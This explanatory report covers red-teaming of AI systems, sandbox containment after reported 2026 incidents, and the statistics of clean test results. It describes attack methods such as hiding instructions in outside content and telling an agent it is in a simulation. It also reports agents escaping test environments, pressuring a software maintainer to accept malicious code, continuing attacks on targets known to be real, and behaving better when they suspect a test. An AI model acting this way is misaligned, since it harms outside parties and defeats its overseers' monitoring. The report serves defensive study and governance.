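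The number of testers is a poor guide to a team's strength. A few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the Gray Swan results. The researchers identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes of wording, and four of the five were each the work of one person. A company choosing between ten more generalists and one outstanding attacker should probably hire the attacker, unless it needs the generalists' language skills or professional knowledge.

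The company has to set the hours for testing beforehand, because it can't count on reaching a point where new attacks stop working. In the competition, successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. The company can sensibly base the hours on the resources of the attacker it is imitating. A few days may be enough to imitate a casual attacker but not a criminal gang.

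*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed exercises from 2023 and earlier. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two companies reported testing for six or seven months before release. None of the exercises had its full costs published, which makes it hard for others to judge what a serious exercise requires. If an exercise's budget was too small, its records will list harms that testers spent few or no hours on.

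Testers also need suitable access. The product's interface shows what a customer would see, while a programming interface lets testers send thousands of attempts. The company's staff could also read the instructions and filters around the model. This speeds up the search for flaws, but the results show what an attacker with inside knowledge could do, and the team should say so. Testers who spend weeks reading abusive material also need breaks and access to mental health support.

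### Attack by hand and by machine

People are better at inventing attacks and combining them. In one Microsoft operation, testers used instructions in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then hid further instructions in outside content to make the system write a script calling those functions, and they ran the script to extract private data. In another operation, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when testers wrote the same requests on a picture.

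Automated tools can test more cases than people can by hand. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT rewrites prompts, encodes them in different ways, runs known attack strategies and scores the answers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeating prompts shows how often the model fails. In a test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

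More mathematical attacks use the model's internal calculations to find a string of text that makes it comply. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise trying simple methods first, because real attackers rarely have the access or computing power for mathematical ones. This is good advice for most products. But a developer's own team has full access to the model's weights, and if the company worries that the weights could be stolen, or plans to publish them, the team should also try attacks that someone with the weights could carry out.

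The two approaches work best in sequence. For its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had a language model write many variations on prompts from human testers, then used the larger set as a repeatable test. A team that does this can mistake a large number of attacks for a wide variety. In the most successful family of attacks in the Gray Swan competition, contestants told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a fake control panel, and this produced 63 nearly identical successes. Counting them as 63 discoveries exaggerates how much the contestants found, but recording only one leaves out that the trick worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

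AI agents can now carry out some of the attacks, which adds a risk that they escape from the test. The US agencies advise using them only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems, so this method depends on good isolation.

### Grade the results, repair and attack again

A program can reliably check whether an agent deleted a file, but judging a paragraph of advice is harder, and companies increasingly use another language model to do it. This is cheap and works well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they used human experts. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that AI judges can give higher grades to longer answers and to models from their own developer, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Experts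 cost more and work slowly, so a reasonable compromise is to grade everything with software and have experts regrade the most serious cases, along with the representative sample that the international network recommends. If the experts and the software often disagree, the grades or the definition of failure aren't yet reliable enough to support a decision.

Testers sometimes find behaviour that breaks no existing rule. The company then has to decide whether to write a new rule or accept the behaviour, and testers shouldn't make that decision alone.

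Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and product teams fix them. This keeps the red team from judging its own fixes, but a busy product team can leave a finding untouched for months. In the alternative, purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together continuously. Fixes come faster, but the attackers gradually become responsible for the defences they are supposed to break. Either arrangement needs a named person and a deadline for each serious finding. In the older exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed, it was often difficult to tell whether the company had dealt with a risk adequately.

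After a repair, the team should repeat the original attack and try new versions of it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same unrepaired models, many failed. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked. The team should repeat the attack many times on both the original and the repaired system.

Results also depend on where the attacks come from. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A developer that retests a new model only with attacks collected from a weak predecessor will overestimate the new model's resistance.

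Microsoft repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times for its Phi-3 language models. Repeating the cycle catches problems that the repairs introduce. It also takes time, which puts the team in conflict with anyone who has promised a launch date.

### Decide who can delay the release

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All of them found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The paper argues that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

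The six cases support this only in part. In each, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and the company may have fixed enough of it to justify the release. But outsiders can't tell a sound decision to proceed from one that managers made before testing began. According to the paper, conflicts of interest may also keep an internal team from ever recommending that a model be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually can't enforce it.

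Much depends on whom the team reports to. If it reports to the head of the product, repairs can start the same day, but the person with the most to lose from a delay controls what senior management hears. The head of safety or security is less involved in sales, but may have designed the safeguards the team is attacking. The board of directors is even less involved in sales, but it meets only occasionally and can't supervise daily work. A workable combination is to have the head of safety or security manage the team and give the team's leader the right to take an unresolved finding straight to a board committee. Bonuses that depend on the launch date would undermine any of these arrangements.

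The company must also decide what the team can do when it objects to a release. A temporary hold is better than an advisory role or a permanent veto. The team can stop the release until a named executive overrules it in writing, with a copy to the board, so the company can still release the model but someone has to take responsibility for doing so. If the team could only advise, a manager could ignore it without any record. A permanent veto would give testers control over a decision that also involves the product's benefits and the company's finances, and they might hesitate to use it.

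The agencies' October 2026 practices advise organisations to start or resume training, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This makes those leaders accountable, but they usually want the release too, so their approval is more credible if they have to explain in writing why they rejected the red team's advice. Two signs of a weak arrangement are that findings become milder between the team's draft and the version executives read, and that the team has not objected to any of a series of releases.

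### What internal audit adds

Internal auditors are staff or contractors who check whether a company's controls work and report to its board instead of to the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies have used them for decades. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues propose that AI developers use them too. They connect the idea to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to assign responsibility for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks properly.

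An internal auditor would do a different job from the red team. If the team reports 40 successful attacks on the email assistant, the auditor needn't look for a 41st. She would check whether the team tested the version the company released, whether anyone changed the definition of failure halfway through, and whether the repairs took place. Gomez and colleagues set out the main options for such a function:

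| Choice | Option | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model | Examines the source of the danger directly | Goes out of date fastest and needs scarce specialists |
| Scope | The systems around it | Shows whether access controls and monitoring work in practice | Can't show how dangerous the model is |
| Scope | Governance | Costs least, and findings stay valid longest | Good procedures can hide technical failures |
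| Staffing | In-house | Knows the company and keeps secrets inside it | Outsiders may not trust it |
| Staffing | Mixed | Combines inside knowledge with outside specialists | Needs careful coordination |
| Staffing | Outsourced | Quick to set up and looks independent | Sends sensitive information outside; the firm may also sell the company other services |
| Frequency | Annual | Standard practice and sustainable | Findings may be stale before the next audit |
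| Frequency | Half-yearly or quarterly | Catches changes sooner | Takes a lot of staff time |
| Frequency | When something happens | Can report on a new risk in six to eight weeks | Gives only limited assurance |
| Frequency | Continuous and automated | Finds problems almost at once | Expensive to build, and the tools need checking too |

Gomez and colleagues favour an audit chief inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. This suits red-teaming because the records contain working attacks that the company won't want to send to a contractor. However, staff moving from the red team to the audit team need a waiting period, or they would be checking their own work.

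Annual audits are too slow on their own. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between one audit and the next. A developer could have auditors check the red-team records before each major release, carry out a fuller review once a year, and order a special review after a serious incident.

Auditors who see only policies can judge whether a procedure is well designed but not whether anyone follows it. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it left known flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. To check whether a red team follows its procedures, auditors need its logs and the freedom to interview testers without their managers present.

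The case for internal audit rests mostly on experience in other industries. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks on AI developers yet extend to company-wide governance. Internal auditors might also end up approving whatever management wants. Having them report to the board makes this less likely only if the directors are willing to act on bad news.

### A checklist that outsiders could verify

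Governments could require the records below without prescribing any particular attack. An outsider with access to the company's files could check each one. Public competitions offer some evidence of how skilled the company's own attackers were, because they set many strangers against the same models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them for finding attacks that fixed tests miss. Gray Swan has continued its competition through 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If strangers quickly break a model that the company's team called secure, the team needs better attackers or more time.

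| The developer keeps | The outsider checks |
|---|---|
| A dated statement of the harms, the attackers imitated and the results that would delay release | The date is earlier than the first logged attack |
| The exact version tested, with its safeguards and settings | It matches the released model, or the company explains every difference |
| A written definition of failure and a threshold | Nobody changed either after testing began without recording why |
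| Testers' roles and expertise, and the hours spent on each harm | The hours match the logs, and the report names any harm the team didn't test |
| The methods tried by hand and by machine, including those that failed | A sample of the logged attacks gives similar results when someone repeats it |
| Grading rules, and experts' grades for a sample | An independent grader mostly agrees with the original grades |
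| A named owner and a deadline for each serious finding | The repair happened before release, or an executive signed to accept the risk |
| Results of retests on the old and new versions | Someone other than the person who made the repair ran the tests, and tried new attacks |
| The red team's recommendation and the signed release decision | Executives saw the team's own wording, and any overruling gives reasons |
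| Internal audit's report on the exercise | Board minutes show that directors received it and what they did about it |

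## Keeping the models under test contained

To find out the most a model can do, testers often have to switch off its safeguards and give it an attacker's tools. A model that refuses to write attack code will fail a hacking test even if it is very good at hacking, and a model that can't run programs or look things up may fail too. But these changes also make the tested agent more dangerous than the version customers get. If testers haven't isolated it properly, it can reach real systems, as happened repeatedly in 2026.

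### The incidents of 2026

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, to compare a new practice network with an existing one. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) explains that AISI turned off the classifiers that guard against misuse to measure maximum capability. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

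In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The other five models took no such action, but the tests averaged about 17 runs per model, so this is weak evidence that they never would.

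AISI was not alone. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models left their test environments and broke into real systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that these four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and thinks the real number is probably above 80. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. Such different estimates suggest that the companies often weren't monitoring their models closely enough to know how many incidents there were.

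| When | What was under test | Who was affected | Who noticed or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Google's Gemini | Three companies | Google confirmed it about four months later |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, among others | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, then OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
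| July 25–28, 2026 | Seven models at AISI | A software maintainer and other people online | The maintainer rejected the code; AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers |
| Disclosed in late July 2026 | Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research prototype | Three organisations | Anthropic, when it reviewed old runs |
| Disclosed on August 4, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test by the contractor Irregular | The owner of a real website | OpenAI disclosed it |
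| Disclosed in August 2026 | A Meta model, in a security test | An outside company | Meta disclosed it |

In the better-documented cases, the tester's own monitoring never stopped an agent before it reached someone outside. Anthropic found its three incidents only by reviewing 141,006 past runs. Two of the affected organisations it contacted had not noticed anything, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

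The incidents had different causes. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't escape. Anthropic's incidents and the one on August 4 involved test environments from Irregular that were supposed to be sealed but were connected to the internet. SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one fault in one test scenario, so a single contractor's mistake affected at least two of the largest developers. In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke out of an isolated environment. Narrower internet access would have prevented AISI's incident, and a check before the run could have caught Irregular's fault. Against agents that can break out, testers need several barriers and a quick way to stop the run.

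Testers can't count on the agent to stop itself. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how Anthropic's three models behaved when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 concluded that it was on the live internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was still in a simulation. The research prototype stopped, though only after going further than Anthropic would have liked. The newest model behaved best, but three cases are far too few to establish a trend.

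### What the American and Australian advice covers

Two sets of official advice followed. On October 16, the US agencies CISA, NIST and the NSA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. On November 12, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), which had separately warned organisations about the risks of misaligned AI, published *Securing AI testing environments*.

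The American advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Australian advice is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI's cyber capabilities, including at companies that want to use AI in their own defences. The Australian advice therefore covers a bank trying out an agent to protect its network. The American advice covers a laboratory training an agent for long tasks unrelated to hacking, which the Australian advice probably does not.

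The US agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, an agent might find an open internet connection and not use it. Such events are worth recording because the next agent may use the connection.

A control incident requires an agent's actions to be "uninstructed", which can be hard to decide. In the Irregular test that OpenAI disclosed, the fictional target's name matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. This probably counts as a control incident, because the operator intended the model to attack only a simulation, and NIST, NSA and CISA count breaches of implicit limits on the task, as well as the exploitation of misconfigurations caused by human error. But a company that wanted to keep its number of incidents low could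 argue that it doesn't count, since in one sense the model did as instructed.

### Before the run

Both sets of advice start by limiting what the agent can reach. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving it only the access its task requires and, where possible, running it on infrastructure that the tester uses once and discards. If the agent needs network access, it should reach only approved destinations, through a monitored gateway. Testers should also restrict messages between agents to intended channels, and watch especially for any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes often. ASD's ACSC recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, and giving it short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.

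These limits can make a test less realistic, because an agent cut off from the internet may do worse than a real attacker with the same model. Testers can restore some realism by copying useful tools into the sealed environment beforehand, but they can't copy the whole internet. When they have to choose, they should accept a less realistic test and say so in the results, because a more realistic one would expose strangers to risks they haven't agreed to.

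Instructions are a weaker form of control. The US agencies advise telling agents clearly what the task includes and forbids. This is sensible because faulty prompts in some AISI runs made the task harder and pushed the model towards more extreme methods, according to ETV Bharat. But Irregular's environments had real internet access even though testers had told the models they had none. ASD's ACSC warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, and in the riskiest tests the testers have already turned some of those safeguards off.

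The US agencies want senior leaders to approve the run, but they allow one risk assessment to cover several runs, the National Law Review reports. If each run needed its own assessment, a laboratory that runs thousands of tests would need thousands of approvals, and executives would soon sign them without reading them. However, staff might reuse an approval after the environment has changed. A leader could prevent this by approving only a particular configuration, so that a new network connection or a more capable model requires a new assessment.

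### Watching the agent and stopping it

According to the National Law Review, the US agencies want operators to monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. The agencies also want operators to set "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent gets outside its boundary, and to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to watch and restrain their models during tests. The companies say, reasonably, that there is too much data for people to read. But a monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. In incident investigations, the agencies want the key facts verified by humans and cross-checked by models from a different family.

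AISI's experience shows why fast detection matters. Its team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on July 28, but the tests had begun on July 25. In response to the summer's incidents, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for real-time oversight, and its chief technology officer said that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents also warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react.

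The US agencies therefore recommend stopping an affected agent automatically and pausing similar ones. Automatic shutdown will sometimes end a harmless run, but repeating a test costs much less than repairing another company's systems. Staff should then revoke any credentials the agent obtained and rebuild the environment. They also have to preserve the evidence, including the model's weights, its logs and records of any actions the controls blocked. When the infrastructure is disposable, deleting it can destroy the only record of what happened.

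A shutdown procedure that nobody has practised may fail when it is needed. The US agencies recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. ASD's ACSC makes tested emergency shutdown one of its key actions, and wants operators to be able to isolate systems or stop a test. A useful drill would be to trigger an alarm without warning and measure how long it takes every agent to stop.

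The agencies also tell organisations to define how severe different incidents are, but have left their own severity scale to future work. Until they publish one, two laboratories could rate the same event very differently.

### Restarting

An operator shouldn't restart just because the agent has stopped. The US agencies recommend rebuilding from verified versions of the model and software, fixing or reporting the flaws the agent exploited, and checking that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. The National Law Review describes an especially useful test: staff replay the agent's recorded actions to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught them. Staff also need to test variations of those actions, as they would after fixing a jailbreak. The operator should also document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

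Incidents during training need extra care. Because training changes how a model behaves, a careless correction could reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident, or teach the model to do it less visibly. The agencies ask developers to design recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes.

OpenAI resumed work gradually after the Hugging Face incident. It paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored a more restricted way of running code. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer so that it could use smaller runs to gather evidence about the models'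 behaviour and the safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI applied the strictest controls to cyber-related work and its Astra models, and prioritised moving safety research into the secured environments. That priority makes sense, because a long pause in safety research would leave the company less able to judge whether it could safely resume other work.

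### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten controls on internet access, introduce real-time monitoring of runs, and reassess how it designs evaluations and their environments. On October 1, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC.

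AISI described the changes as a first phase and said it could resume most of its evaluation activity, so some remained suspended. In August it had also been uncertain about when the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far it believed it was in a fictional test. On October 23 AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the software project. Barriers can be improved without knowing the reason, but the design of future tests depends on it, because an agent that mistakes reality for an exercise needs different treatment from one that knows the difference and proceeds anyway.

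### The organisations outside the laboratory

In TechRadar, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes the main criticism of the American document, arguing that the agencies wrote it for the laboratories and left out the victims. He points out that none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. Services Australia, for example, had no test or agent of its own to contain or shut down when an OpenAI agent accessed its Medicare portal.

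He is right about the audience. NIST, NSA and CISA address organisations that train or evaluate agents, and say the practices may also apply to those that deploy them, but they don't address bystanders. They do say that laboratories should set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and a later practice covers notifying those parties. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code at the end of July, for example, would have needed such a channel. The document has no advice for victims on protecting themselves.

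His complaint about the definition is only partly convincing. An agent that attacks a company because an outsider tricked it does the same damage as one that acts on its own, yet the agencies don't count the first case as a control incident. For the victim, though, it is still an ordinary cyber incident, so existing advice on cyberattacks applies. The distinction is useful to the laboratory, which has to know whether to look for an intruder or a fault in its own agent.

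He also objects that the four monitoring layers omit the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act in other companies' systems. The omission matters more after deployment than in a sealed test, where an agent should have few accounts. But he is right that a laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls. If an agent has obtained a password to someone else's system, the owner has to change it, and can't do that without knowing what happened.

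Australia has dealt with this in *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, in which ASD's ACSC advises testers and also advises organisations on reducing their exposure. NIST plans to update its general incident response guidance and convene a group on monitoring and containing agents, but MeriTalk reports that it has set no deadlines. In the meantime, an American company that finds an agent in its network can treat it as an ordinary intrusion by preserving the logs, revoking the agent's access and looking for anything it left behind.

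## What red-team results prove and how to record them

If a red team gets a company's email assistant to forward a private letter to a stranger, confirms this in the logs and repeats it, the company knows that the assistant has a weakness. If the team tries for a week and fails, the company knows only that these testers, with these attacks and this much time, didn't find a weakness. A clean result is still evidence, and simple statistics can show how strong that evidence is if several assumptions hold.

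### How much 300 clean attempts are worth

Suppose each attack has the same chance p of working and the attempts don't affect one another. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible when every attempt has failed, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p, which gives about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, that limit is about 1%. The real rate may be much lower, or zero, but if it were above 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures would have been less than 5%.

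Even a 1% success rate per attempt matters, because attackers can try again. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance at that rate with 100 tries | Attacker's chance with 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
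| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

To be confident that the attacker's chance of success is below 10%, testers need about 30 clean attempts for every try they expect the attacker to make. This is feasible for a scammer who sends a few hundred emails, but not for a chatbot that answers billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for that case that needs fewer tests. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, then uses the pattern among the riskiest queries to forecast what will happen with up to about 1,000 times as many. The forecast is unreliable if the sample of test queries is poor.

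### When a clean result is strong evidence

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that testing is still useful despite these figures, because clean results are informative about common failures, though nearly worthless for rare ones, and that a developer can calculate how rare a failure must be before clean results stop being informative.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output at a given rate and that it does so at half that rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. A model with a 1% harm rate would get through all 520 without a failure about 0.5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate about 7% of the time. A clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely from the safer model, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so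 a clean result is only about 1.3 times as likely from the safer model and is weak evidence.

To shift the odds tenfold, a developer needs 458 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, and about 46,000 when it is 0.01%. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, as Kaur assumes, a clean result cannot even double the odds in favour of safety once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur advises developers in this position to stop enlarging the test and look for other evidence. The rate at which models help with biological weapons might be this low, but nobody has measured it well enough to know.

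Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 prompts, this is true for harm rates above about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, about five failures would be expected, so a single failure suggests that the model is better than feared. But Kaur treats whether the model can produce the output at all as a separate question, and one reproduced failure shows that it can. The rate matters for rude replies, but a single success in getting nerve-agent instructions is enough to act on.

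This argument's weak point is its choice of hypotheses. Kaur's safer model still fails 0.5% of the time, and an attacker with 100 tries would succeed against it with probability 39%, so a fourteenfold shift towards "safer" can still leave a product that nobody should release. Developers also don't know the harm rate in advance, so they can't tell which side of Kaur's boundary they are on. The method is more useful if the company first decides which rate it would accept and which would stop the release, then calculates how many attempts without a failure it needs to distinguish the two.

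How large a shift to demand depends on how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay, which nobody can measure precisely. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad. This regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% rate and 92,097 at 0.01%. If the regulator considered it only ten times as bad, about half as many prompts would be enough.

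### Attacks the testers did not try

The 3/n bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as the ones in the test, and real attackers don't choose at random. A model might produce harmful output only when the request is written in a particular cipher. If the test contains no cipher prompts, the model will pass even with thousands more ordinary prompts, but attackers who know the cipher will succeed nearly every time.

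CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a test in which attacks developed for a particular model worked far more often than existing ones. CAISI staff tested an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, using a public set of attacks that hide instructions in emails and files. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and British red-teamers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments that the team hadn't used to develop them.

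*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests 25 times each without changing their meaning, and found that some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This shows the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

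### Attempts that are not independent

Testers often write one attack and reword it many times, and if one wording fails, the others probably will too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. With 25 wordings of each attack and a ρ of only 0.1, 520 attempts are equivalent to about 153 independent attempts. If none succeeds, the highest plausible success rate is then about 2%, rather than about 0.6%.

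The sample is even smaller when an expert adapts each message to the last reply. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. But one campaign can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's campaigns succeed against 90% of models that have a certain weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would when the harm rate is 0.1%. To measure the actual success rate against models with the weakness, a developer has to run the campaign against a model known to have it, which scientists call a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

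Repeating an attack doesn't always help an attacker as much as the simple formula predicts. CAISI tested attacks on five malicious tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, almost all the attacks would have succeeded eventually. They probably didn't because some attacks nearly always fail in some situations. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for such differences between prompts. From 100 samples, the method predicted success rates over 1,000 attempts with 86% less error than a baseline method. The paper also reports that some models that look robust in ordinary tests become vulnerable quickly when attackers can try many times.

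An average also doesn't show how much harm each successful attack could do. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, so two agents could have the same 57% average but pose very different dangers.

### What observing behaviour cannot show

Counting failures works only if failures appear in the test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) considers properties that might not appear, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective. Red-teaming and other behavioural tests therefore can't show that a model has no hidden objective, however many attempts the testers make.

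Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. For each, they compared the model access they judged an outsider would need to check the claims involved with the access outside evaluators usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap", and found that every document had one for at least one kind of claim. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, came closest to having none, because it mostly measures things that show up in behaviour, such as bias and resistance to specified inputs. They gave their worst rating to SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers.

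The argument about hidden objectives is sound, but it concerns a model that recognises every relevant test and never makes a mistake that reveals its objective. Testing is still worthwhile because it can prove that a hidden objective exists if a model fails to recognise a test or makes such a mistake.

The claim that governments now demand proof that a model has no hidden objectives is less convincing. SB 53 asks developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that this presumes developers can rule out hidden objectives, but accept that a company can comply without doing so. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary legal texts, and their ratings depend partly on their view of what access outsiders should have. The 21 documents include a vetoed bill, a non-binding UN resolution and companies' own safety frameworks. The paper is more persuasive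 as a warning to officials not to read "we found no hidden objectives" as "there are none" than as a survey of what the law requires.

Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside evaluators also examine a model's internal activity. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies deception. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A second method is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the activity with activity from a different input to see which parts cause a behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to set pass marks in advance, repeat the developer's analysis on secure hardware and publish the outcome even if the analysis fails.

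Probes may improve the evidence, but a probe can miss a form of deception that its makers didn't include in its training, so a probe that finds nothing needs the same caution as a red team that finds nothing. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that developers could train models to satisfy the probe, and that parts of their proposal are impractical for the largest models. They regard containment and monitoring, which limit the damage a hidden objective could do, as a complement to their proposal.

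### Models that notice the test

Concealment would require a model to recognise tests, and current models often can. The AI Security Institute found that every model it tested in one set of evaluations could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked to. The models may not do this unprompted, or change their behaviour if they do.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes more direct evidence from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. A model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added the thought that it might be in a test. For that model, at least, awareness of testing made the results look better than they should have.

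A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a bank's office, if the model attacks because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 did in one of the summer's incidents. Testers should therefore search the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and report how often they found them. They can do this only if they have access to the reasoning. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. They also tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and those results apply to the released model only if nothing relevant changed after the snapshot.

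### Graders that get it wrong

A red team's failure count is only as reliable as its grading. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open-weight models and used an automated grader to pick out the harmful answers. People then read 6,642 of the flagged answers and judged only 1,437 harmful, even though they counted answers as harmful when the model tried to help but gave instructions that wouldn't work. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, other automated graders did little better than chance. Attacks that generate thousands of answers and keep the worst are especially likely to produce false alarms.

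The researchers didn't check the answers that the grader had passed, so the study provides little evidence about how much harm the grader missed. Missed harm matters more when a company reports a clean result. If a grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, 300 clean attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 1.25%, instead of 1%.

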